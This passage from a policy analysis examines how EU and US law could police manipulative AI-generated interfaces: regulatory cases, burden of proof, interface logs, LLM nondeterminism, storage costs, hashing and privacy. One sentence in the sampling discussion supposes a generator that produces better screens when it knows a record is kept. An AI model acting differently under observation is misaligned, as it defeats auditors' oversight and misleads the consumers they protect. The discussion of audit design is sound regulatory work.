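This matters for generated interfaces because many appear outside online platforms. A shop that sells only its own goods is not a platform, and a chatbot that writes a private page for one user does not obviously publish anything. The Digital Services Act treats search engines separately, so the wording of Article 25 does not cover Google's AI Mode either. Domínguez de Olazábal warns that the two laws would overlap and that their relationship needs clarifying.

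### The decision against X

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act. One of the three violations was the deceptive design of X's blue checkmark. X called accounts with the checkmark "verified", but anyone could pay for one, and X did not meaningfully check who was behind the account.

The other two violations concerned transparency. X's public archive of advertisements lacked important information, such as who had paid for an advertisement, and was slow to use. X also obstructed researchers' access to public data, partly through terms of service that barred them from collecting it independently.

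The checkmark looked the same on every account and stayed in place for years, so the Commission, X and the public could all see what was in dispute. Even so, the Commission took almost two years to reach a decision after opening formal proceedings. If X had generated a different sign of trustworthiness for each reader, the Commission would have needed much more data to make the same case, and the two transparency failures would have made that data harder for outsiders to get.

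### Whether researchers could get the data

A page generated for one logged-in user may not count as publicly accessible, so researchers would probably have to rely on the part of Article 40 of the Digital Services Act that covers non-public data. The article applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

A researcher applies to the national regulator in the country where the company is based. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that the data is necessary. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures companies take against them. Those risks include harm to consumer protection, so a study of manipulation in generated search results could qualify. Google Search is large enough for Article 40 to apply, even though Article 25 does not seem to cover it.

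A researcher could request a sample of generated screens, the results of experiments with different instructions, or records of what data the generator received. But the company has 15 days to ask for changes to the request if it does not have the data, or if access would expose trade secrets or create a serious security risk. A company that discarded its screens could truthfully say it does not have them. It might cite trade secrets or security to protect the generator's instructions, although it would have to propose another way to meet the researcher's needs.

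Article 40 is therefore a realistic way to study how a large generator behaves, but it is poorly suited to investigating a single complaint because applications take time.

Regulators have stronger powers over the same companies. They can require a company to hand over the data they need to check compliance, and to explain how its algorithmic systems work and how it tested them.

### Designs that undermine the rules

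Article 29 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the chapter on digital fairness. Generated interfaces can undermine compliance in many ways without openly breaking a rule.

Article 17 would require companies to let people turn off features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered turning these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. She fears that people will face another set of confusing controls, as they did with cookie banners. An interface generator could put the off switch in a different place every time, or bring back a streak under a new name on the next screen. Article 29 would give an authority grounds to object, but it would need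 records of several screens shown to the same user.

The rule could also apply to a company that showed harmless pages to suspected inspectors and banned designs to customers. It is less clear whether the rule would stop a company from routinely deleting its screens. Deletion makes a violation harder to prove but does not cause one, and companies can have good reasons for it, such as protecting privacy.

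### When nobody intended the design

A company may say that the model chose the grey type and that no employee asked for it or knew about it. EU consumer law gives little weight to this defence. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving UPC, a Hungarian cable company that had told a departing customer the wrong end date for the period he had paid for. The customer relied on the date and had to pay for extra weeks. UPC argued that this was a single mistake involving one person.

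The court held that false information can be a misleading practice even if only one consumer receives it, and that the company's lack of intent is irrelevant. The ruling concerned false information, so it does not automatically cover a layout that is merely unbalanced. But if a generated screen gives one customer a false price or deadline, the company can't avoid liability by saying that nobody else saw it or that the model made a mistake.

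California's privacy regulations address intent more directly. They treat an interface as a dark pattern if it substantially impairs a person's choice, and the company's intent is a factor but not decisive. A company that learns of a harmful interface and leaves it in place may still be responsible. Deliberate ignorance can also count against a company, which would weaken the position of one that never checked its generated pages so that it could deny knowing about them.

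The Californian rule covers a narrower set of screens, mainly those where people consent to the use of their data or exercise their privacy rights. It also depends on the effect an interface actually has, whereas the EU proposal depends on the likely effect. The likely effect may be easier to prove for a screen that only one person saw, because an authority can test a copy on other people.

In May 2025, California's privacy agency fined the clothing retailer Todd Snyder about $345,000, partly because for 40 days a pop-up for refusing data sharing vanished before customers could use it. Todd Snyder had relied on another company's privacy tool, but the agency held the retailer responsible, saying the retailer would have noticed the fault if it had monitored its website. The case did not depend on the dark pattern rule, but a regulator could apply the same reasoning to a shop that blames an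 interface generator it rents from another company.

Responsibility could be harder to assign when several companies contribute to one screen. A shop might supply the prices and sales targets, while a second company supplies the model and a third supplies the assistant that draws the page. Article 10 covers traders who design, organise or operate an interface, which could include more than one of these companies. An authority would need to know whether the grey type came from the shop's instructions, the model or the assistant's style.

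Some of the proposed rules depend on what the trader knows. Article 13 would ban harmful personalised pricing based on profiling if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Article 12 uses the same test for advertising aimed at minors. Traders would not have to process extra data to find out whether these conditions apply. If a generator receives an email about a missed payment and raises a price in response, the company could argue that no employee knew about the email, while the authority could argue that a company knows what its own system uses. Without a clear answer, companies would have an incentive to leave such decisions to the model.

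### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. Under the Commission's guidelines, it can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data, even if nobody intended this.

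The AI Act bans manipulation only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to do so. Paying for an annual streaming plan instead of a monthly one would probably not qualify. Goodwin (2025) notes that chatbots and customer service assistants face few obligations under the Act unless they are explicitly manipulative. Consumer law would be more useful against most misleading sales screens.

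### The dispute over who must prove what

Normally, an authority that accuses a company of an unfair practice has to prove it. Several organisations wanted the Digital Fairness Act to reverse this burden in some cases, so that the company would have to prove that its practice was fair.

In its *Policy Brief DFA* (2026), the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, supported reversing the burden of proof because unfair practices may be hidden in a service's architecture. A company can examine its own code, instructions and experiments, while a customer sees only the result. The DSA Observatory also wanted the law to treat exploiting such an imbalance as a breach of the company's professional duties.

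EDRi and Mozilla also supported reversing the burden of proof. Domínguez de Olazábal's criticism of case-by-case proof suggests one practical reason. Mozilla had studied YouTube from the outside with thousands of volunteers and could still learn only part of how its recommendations worked.

DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, opposed reversing the burden of proof. Businesses have also objected to new obligations more generally. Goutbeek (2025) reported in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* that Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing EU law already dealt with these harms. After the proposal appeared, three retail associations called for better enforcement and for rules that fill real gaps without burdening companies that already comply, according to EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

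The concern behind this opposition is reasonable. Proving that a design does not manipulate anyone is difficult, and a small shop may be unable to afford the research. A company might also have to disclose trade secrets to defend itself against a weak complaint.

The 2005 directive already reverses the burden of proof to a limited extent. Where appropriate in the circumstances, a court or authority can require a company to prove a factual claim, and can treat the claim as false if the evidence is missing or inadequate. The Commission describes its proposal as preserving the directive's substance, so this power should survive. The proposal's Article 10 adds a ban, a blacklist and a way to extend the list, but it creates no presumption that an interface is unfair.

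For a generated screen, the limited reversal would help with some facts but not others. If the screen displayed "only two left", the company would have to show that only two were left. But if the company denied that the screen had displayed this message, the authority would first have to prove that it had. The authority would still have to prove this even under a full reversal on the question of fairness.

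Lawmakers could go further and require the company to prove that a customer's copy of a screen is fake. Suppose 10,000 customers submit copies of manipulative screens, of which 9,900 are genuine and 100 are fake, and the company has kept no records. If neither side can prove whether a copy is genuine, the company wins all 10,000 cases when the burden of proof is on the customers, and loses all 10,000, including the 100 it should have won, when the burden is on the company.

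With these invented numbers, the reversal produces far fewer wrong results. But fakes would probably become more common once a picture was enough to win a refund. A more cautious rule would shift the burden only when other evidence supported the copy. For instance, the customer's account might show a session at the right time, and tests might show that the generator produces similar screens. The company would then have to produce its own record or accept the copy, which would also give companies a reason to keep records.

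### What investigators could demand

Alongside the Digital Fairness Act, the Commission proposed a new regulation on enforcing consumer law, COM(2026) 1120. The Commission currently helps national authorities coordinate their cases but cannot enforce the rules itself. Under the proposals, it could investigate large cross-border cases directly and fine companies up to 6% of their annual worldwide turnover, as Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports. Companies from outside the EU would have to appoint a legal representative in the EU.

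In coordinated cases, national authorities would keep a separate scale, with a maximum fine of at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. A 6% ceiling based on Amazon's 2024 worldwide sales of about $638 billion would have been about $38 billion, compared with the $2.5 billion it agreed to pay in the Prime case.

The new regulation would replace one from 2017, which already lets national authorities make undercover test purchases, demand relevant documents and data in any format, and inspect a company's premises. They can also study, take apart or test a product or service to find evidence. If the replacement keeps these powers and gives the Commission similar ones, investigators could ask for a generator's instructions, the data it receives, the scores used to choose between drafts, and customers' complaints.

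Those documents could also help establish that the Commission has the power to act. Its new powers would cover "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". The 2017 regulation uses this term for violations that harm consumers in at least two-thirds of member states (currently 18), which together have at least two-thirds of the EU's population. If customers in those countries had all seen different screens, a single instruction to make the annual plan more prominent would connect violations that the company could otherwise describe as unrelated mistakes.

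The power to demand documents does not oblige a company to create or keep them. If the company had overwritten its old instructions, investigators could not repeat the complainant's request under the same conditions.

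## Records of what each user was shown

Some laws require companies to keep records, but none requires a general interface log, which is a stored record of what a service showed a particular user and the inputs that produced it. Four existing duties come closest.

| Duty | What the company must keep | For how long | Whether it covers a generated subscription screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of consent (GDPR) | Evidence that a person agreed to the use of personal data | As long as the company uses the data, and longer only if strictly necessary | Only the part that asks for consent |
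| Event logs (EU AI Act) | Automatic records of how a high-risk AI system operated | At least six months | Normally not |
| Advertising archives (Digital Services Act) | Every advertisement on a very large platform or search engine | Until one year after it last appeared | Only paid advertisements within the screen |
| FTC orders | Whatever the order lists, sometimes including screens | Set by each order | Yes, if an order against that company says so |

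### Proof of consent

Under Article 7(1) of the GDPR, a company that relies on consent to use someone's personal data must be able to show that the person consented. This already places the burden of proof on the company, as several organisations wanted the Digital Fairness Act to do. The company can choose its own method, but EU guidance suggests keeping information about the session, a description of the consent process at the time and a copy of what the person was told. A company can't prove consent just by saying that its website had the right settings.

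France's data protection authority, CNIL, is more specific about the banners that ask for consent to cookies. CNIL's *Recommandation proposant des modalités pratiques de mise en conformité* (2026) lists four kinds of evidence that a company can use, alone or with others:

- each version of the code, held by a third party, or a timestamped digital fingerprint of the code on a public platform;
- a timestamped screenshot for each version of the site or app;
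- regular audits by outsiders;
- timestamped records of the consent tool's settings.

Companies can't leave this work to their partners. In 2023, CNIL fined the advertising company Criteo €40 million for several breaches of the GDPR, including its failure to show that people had consented to its cookies on other companies' websites. According to the law firm Freshfields, Criteo had no measures to check that its partners obtained valid consent, had not audited them, and had no contract terms requiring them to supply proof. A shop that rents an interface generator could have the same problem if it can't get records from the generator's owner.

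When thousands of people see the same cookie banner, one screenshot per version is enough. If a generator writes the banner, every user may get a different version. CNIL's *Draft recommendation concerning session replay tools* (2026) confirms that, for cookies, companies need only prove the process they use to obtain consent. But a generator can follow the same process and produce a fair banner for one person and a misleading one for the next. CNIL may say more about this, because its staff were still working on proof of consent in June 2026, according to CNIL's slides (2026).

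The simplest solution is to insert the same fixed consent box into every screen rather than generating a new one each time. The company would then need only one screenshot of each version of the box and a record of which version each person saw.

If the screen that steered the person towards the annual streaming plan also had a box asking for permission to read their email, Article 7(1) would apply to that box. It would not require the company to prove how it displayed the monthly plan, because a company normally bills a subscriber under a contract.

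### Event logs under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Other laws, particularly on data protection, can override the six-month minimum for keeping these logs (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*).

These duties have not started yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. Only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared by October.

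An ordinary shopping assistant is not a high-risk system. Annex III covers areas such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. If one system both set the price of a customer's health insurance and generated the screen that offered it, the logging duty would probably apply.

Even then, the log might not record what the user saw on the screen. The Act does not specify which data a company must record, as the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out, so the company has to decide based on its own risk assessment. An insurer might log the customer's risk score and the price but not the size of the "Decline" button.

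### Advertising archives and FTC orders

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to publish a searchable archive of the advertisements they show. Each entry must include the advertisement's content, who paid for it, when it ran, which groups it was aimed at and how many people it reached. The archive must not contain personal data about the people who saw the advertisements.

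The archive would capture a paid advertisement inside a generated search result, but not the rest of the screen. It also leaves out a platform's offers for its own subscriptions, because nobody pays the platform to show them. If a generator reworded an advertisement for every user, the archive could have millions of entries, each shown to one person. Outsiders could still search the entries for false deadlines.

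The Amazon order is the closest existing model for an interface log. According to Proskauer's *Beyond the Click-to-Cancel Rule*, Amazon must keep detailed records of every iteration of its enrolment and cancellation screens, including hidden links and hover text. This is easy with a few dozen designs, but if a generator wrote a different sign-up page for each customer, every page could count as a new iteration that Amazon would have to keep.

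But the order covers only Prime in the United States and any membership programme that replaces it.

### What an interface log would contain

Suppose that a law required a log for the service that steered one person towards an annual streaming plan. The service could build the log in five steps:

1. When the request arrives, the service gives the session a number and records the time, the request, the model version, the instructions, the user data, the experiment group and the optimisation target.
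2. While the model works, the service saves the results of its searches and other tools.
3. When the page is ready, the service saves the final code, after any post-processing, together with the images.
4. When the browser draws the page, the service saves a picture of it.
5. Until the session ends, the service records what the user does.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Rendered screen | What did the user see? |
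| Code | Was the box ticked from the start, and does the countdown clock restart? |
| Model version | Did the problem begin with a new model? |
| Instructions | Did staff ask for the annual plan to stand out? |
| User data supplied | Did the generator know about the missed payment? |
| Tool results | Did the stock figure come from the shop's database, or did the model invent it? |
| Experiment group | Was the company showing other customers a clearer screen? |
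| Optimisation target | Did the company score pages on clarity or on sales? |
| User's actions | Did the user look for the monthly plan or try to cancel? |

Several fields in a record can together distinguish between causes that produce the same screen. If the instructions include "feature the annual plan", the company's staff made the decision. If they don't, but the service scored its drafts on predicted revenue, the selection process is the likely cause. If neither applies, the model may have copied a common design from its training data. The company could be liable in all three cases, but an authority would want different changes in each.

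A picture of the screen is harder to get than the code, because the user's browser draws the page and the company never sees the result. The same code can look different on a phone, where a price visible on a large monitor may be below the edge of the screen. The company could draw its own copy at the same window size, or add a script that sends back the layout from the user's browser. The Google prototype already added a script that reported errors.

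A record of the user's actions would also matter for refunds. The order from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington covers customers who started Amazon's cancellation process without finishing it and those who accidentally accepted an offer to stay. Without a record of clicks, a company would have to rely on what customers said they did.

### Why the inputs are not enough

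If a company keeps only the inputs and generates the screen again when someone complains, the new screen could easily differ from the original.

A language model writes a page one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible token a probability at each step. Services usually choose among the likely tokens at random, so two runs soon diverge. Engineers can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, but the output can still vary.

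This happens because a computer rounds numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds them can change the result. In common software, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A difference this small can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an example in which "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A slight numerical change turns these into 0.499 and 0.500, so the model writes "butter" and generates every later token from a different text.

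Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the calculations. A customer's page can therefore depend on how busy the service was at that moment, which a record of the customer's inputs would not show. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which identified variation in batch size as a primary reason most language model services give inconsistent answers.

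*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a small test of this effect. The experimenters ran one prompt through the Qwen3-8B model with greedy decoding, first alone and then in four different batches. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output differed from the original at token 58. In the other three batches, which had 32 or 128 prompts, it stayed the same. Because the test used only one prompt, it shows that the problem can occur, but not how often.

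Hardware can also change a model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the outputs of greedy decoding varied across 12 settings with different types and numbers of graphics processors and different batch sizes. The variation almost disappeared when the calculations used 32-bit numbers, but these take up twice as much memory as the usual 16-bit ones.

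Long pages give small differences more chances to matter. Suppose that a page has 15,000 tokens and that a rerun has a one in 100,000 chance of diverging at each. The chance of at least one divergence is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 14%

The figure of one in 100,000 is invented, and many divergences would be harmless. But a company could not promise that a regenerated page matched the one a customer saw.

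Engineers can fix the rounding problem with specially written software, which has let some systems produce identical outputs in repeated runs even when the batches changed. A company that used such software and also stored the random seed (the number that determines the random choices) could in principle regenerate its pages exactly.

Regenerating a discarded interface would require the same model that produced it. Many companies rent their models, and a provider can change or withdraw one without giving its customers a copy. OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and supplies a "system fingerprint" that helps customers track changes to its system. The fingerprint would be worth logging, but it can't be used to restore an old model.

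A company has to store the page itself to establish what one customer saw, but the inputs are also worth keeping. Prices, stock levels and search results may have changed by the time someone complains, but the company can log the original data and feed them to the model again. An auditor can also use the saved inputs to estimate how often the generator produces a given design.

### What storage would cost

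Suppose that a service generates 100 million screens a day and that the code for each takes up 50 kilobytes:

100,000,000 × 50 kilobytes = 5 terabytes a day

If the service kept every screen for 90 days, it would hold 450 terabytes. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a plausible price for cloud storage, this would cost about $9,000 a month. If screenshots and generated images added one megabyte to each screen, the service would store 105 terabytes a day, and keeping 90 days of data would cost about $189,000 a month.

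These are small amounts for a service of this size, which would spend about $3 million a month on generation even if each screen cost only a tenth of a cent. The instructions would add little, because the service could store each version once and refer to it by number.

A service could store much less by keeping only a random sample of its records. It could also assemble its screens from a component catalogue, the fixed set of approved parts that some generators use, and record only which parts the model requested, in what order and with what words. The table assumes that each record of this second kind takes two kilobytes.

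| Method | Storage per day, without images | Measuring how common a pattern is | Settling one person's complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every screen in full | 5 terabytes | Yes | Yes |
| Random 1% of sessions | 50 gigabytes | Yes, unless the pattern is extremely rare | For one complaint in 100 |
| Compact records of catalogue parts | 200 gigabytes | Yes | Yes, if the company also keeps the catalogue and the drawing software |

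A 1% sample would contain a million screens a day. A pattern that appeared on one screen in 10,000 would appear in the sample about 100 times a day, which is plenty for an auditor. But the company would have no record of the session for 99 out of 100 people who complained.

The sample should consist of whole sessions. If the service sampled 1% of screens separately, the chance of keeping all four pages of a cancellation process like Amazon's would be 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. The service should also choose the sessions before the model starts writing, so that it can't leave out its worst screens, and hide the choice from the model, so that the model can't produce better screens when a record is being kept.

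Compact records are the best compromise for screens where people spend money, but they don't work for interfaces generated as free-form code. The company would also have to keep every old version of the catalogue and of the software that draws the parts. Otherwise, if an update turned a grey button white, redrawing an old record would show a screen the customer never saw.

### What a hash can prove

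A company that stores its own log could alter it before an investigation, but a cryptographic hash makes the alteration detectable. A hash function converts a file of any length into a short string of characters, the digital fingerprint mentioned earlier. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a modern function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

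The company would calculate each record's hash at the end of the session and file it with an authority or publish it. Years later, an investigator could hash the record again and compare the two hashes. If they differed, someone had changed the record. The authority would hold only the hash, which does not reveal what was on the screen. The company should add random characters to each record before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess the contents of a simple record and check the guess against the hash.

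The company can publish one hash a day instead of 100 million. It joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left, which takes 27 rounds. That final hash depends on every record from that day. To check one record against it, an investigator needs only the record and 27 other hashes, which total less than a kilobyte.

If the company later deletes a record, it can no longer produce the file that matches the hash, so an auditor can detect the deletion. But hashes can't reveal a session that the company never logged, because that session has no hash. They also can't show that a record is accurate. If the customer saw grey type and the logging program saved a version with clear black type, the false record would still match its hash.

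An auditor can test for omissions by running, say, 1,000 undisclosed sessions and then asking the company for the records. If the company left out 1% of sessions at random, the chance that none of the auditor's would be missing is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If it left out 0.1%, the chance would be 37%. A company that left out only its most manipulative screens could pass this test if the auditor's accounts never received them.

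To help guard against false records, the company could digitally sign every page by attaching a code that only it could produce but anyone could check. The user's copy would then be good evidence that the company had sent that page, so the company could no longer dismiss it as a fake. Browsers already use encryption to protect pages on their way to the user, but this does not give the user a signature to show to others. The signature would cover the page's source code and not a screenshot, so the user would have to save the page itself.

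### A store of intimate personal data

The main objection to interface logs is that they could do more harm than the designs they record. People ask assistants about debts, illnesses and divorces, and a full log would contain their questions, everything they clicked and the emails the generator read. Criminals could steal the log, and a company could study it to learn which customers give in to pressure.

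CNIL's draft on session replay deals with a similar problem. Session replay tools record how people use a website or app, including their clicks, scrolling and typing, so that the company can play the visit back. CNIL warns that these tools can amount to permanent tracking and reveal people's habits, interests and sometimes sensitive data. The non-binding draft recommends random sampling, strict limits on who can see the recordings, and no collection of passwords or bank details.

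Some of its other recommendations would conflict with an audit. One is that the tools should, by default, hide images, forms and any text that a website fills in automatically. On a generated screen, the hidden content could include the price and the false deadline. A log could hide what the user typed but keep the words, prices and buttons that the company supplied.

CNIL also says that companies need users' consent for session replay, because the tools read information from people's devices and a website can work without them. A company that only logged the pages it sent from its own server would probably avoid that rule, though the GDPR would still apply. A script that recorded clicks in the browser would be harder to justify without consent, unless a law required the recording.

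One reply to the objection is to delete records quickly. CNIL recommends keeping recordings for only a few hours when their purpose is customer support, and for a few months when it is to find errors or improve a design. But someone who starts a 30-day free trial may not notice the first charge until two months later, when a log kept for a few hours would be long gone. For screens that lead to a payment, it would be better to keep records for a few months after the first charge, and longer if the customer complains.

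The service could also record far fewer screens, since nobody needs a log of, for example, an interactive diagram of the pH scale. CNIL suggests recording only when a particular event occurs or, if the earlier part of the session matters, recording everything and deleting it soon afterwards unless the event has occurred. For an interface log, the event could be a payment, a request for consent or an attempt to cancel. If 2% of sessions included such an event, the service would keep 100 gigabytes a day instead of five terabytes. The rule would have to count every attempt to cancel, even if the customer gave up, because the abandoned attempts may contain the worst obstruction.

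Random sampling fully protects most people, but it exposes those in the sample as much as a full log would. It is better suited to keeping long-term records than to investigating complaints. The FTC first demanded documents about Amazon Prime in March 2021, when the cancellation process was about five years old. If Amazon had generated that process for each user and deleted every record after 90 days, the records from the early years would have been lost. A small sample with users' details removed could have preserved some of them.

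Another option is to let only authorities read the log. The company would encrypt the records, and an authority or an independent body would hold the key. This would prevent the company from using the log to improve its sales techniques, but also from using it to find its own mistakes, so it would need a separate sample for testing. An authority with access to millions of private sessions could also misuse them. Splitting the key between the authority and a court, so that both were needed to open a record, would reduce that risk but slow down investigations.

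Users could also hold the records. After a purchase, the service could send the customer a signed copy of the screens with the receipt and keep only the hashes. The customer would decide whether to show the copy to anyone. This option protects privacy best, and it would have given the person who chose the annual plan stronger evidence than a disputed picture. But people delete old emails and, as the AI Watchdog experiment suggested, rarely report manipulation, so an authority would still need a sample from the company to estimate how many screens were misleading.
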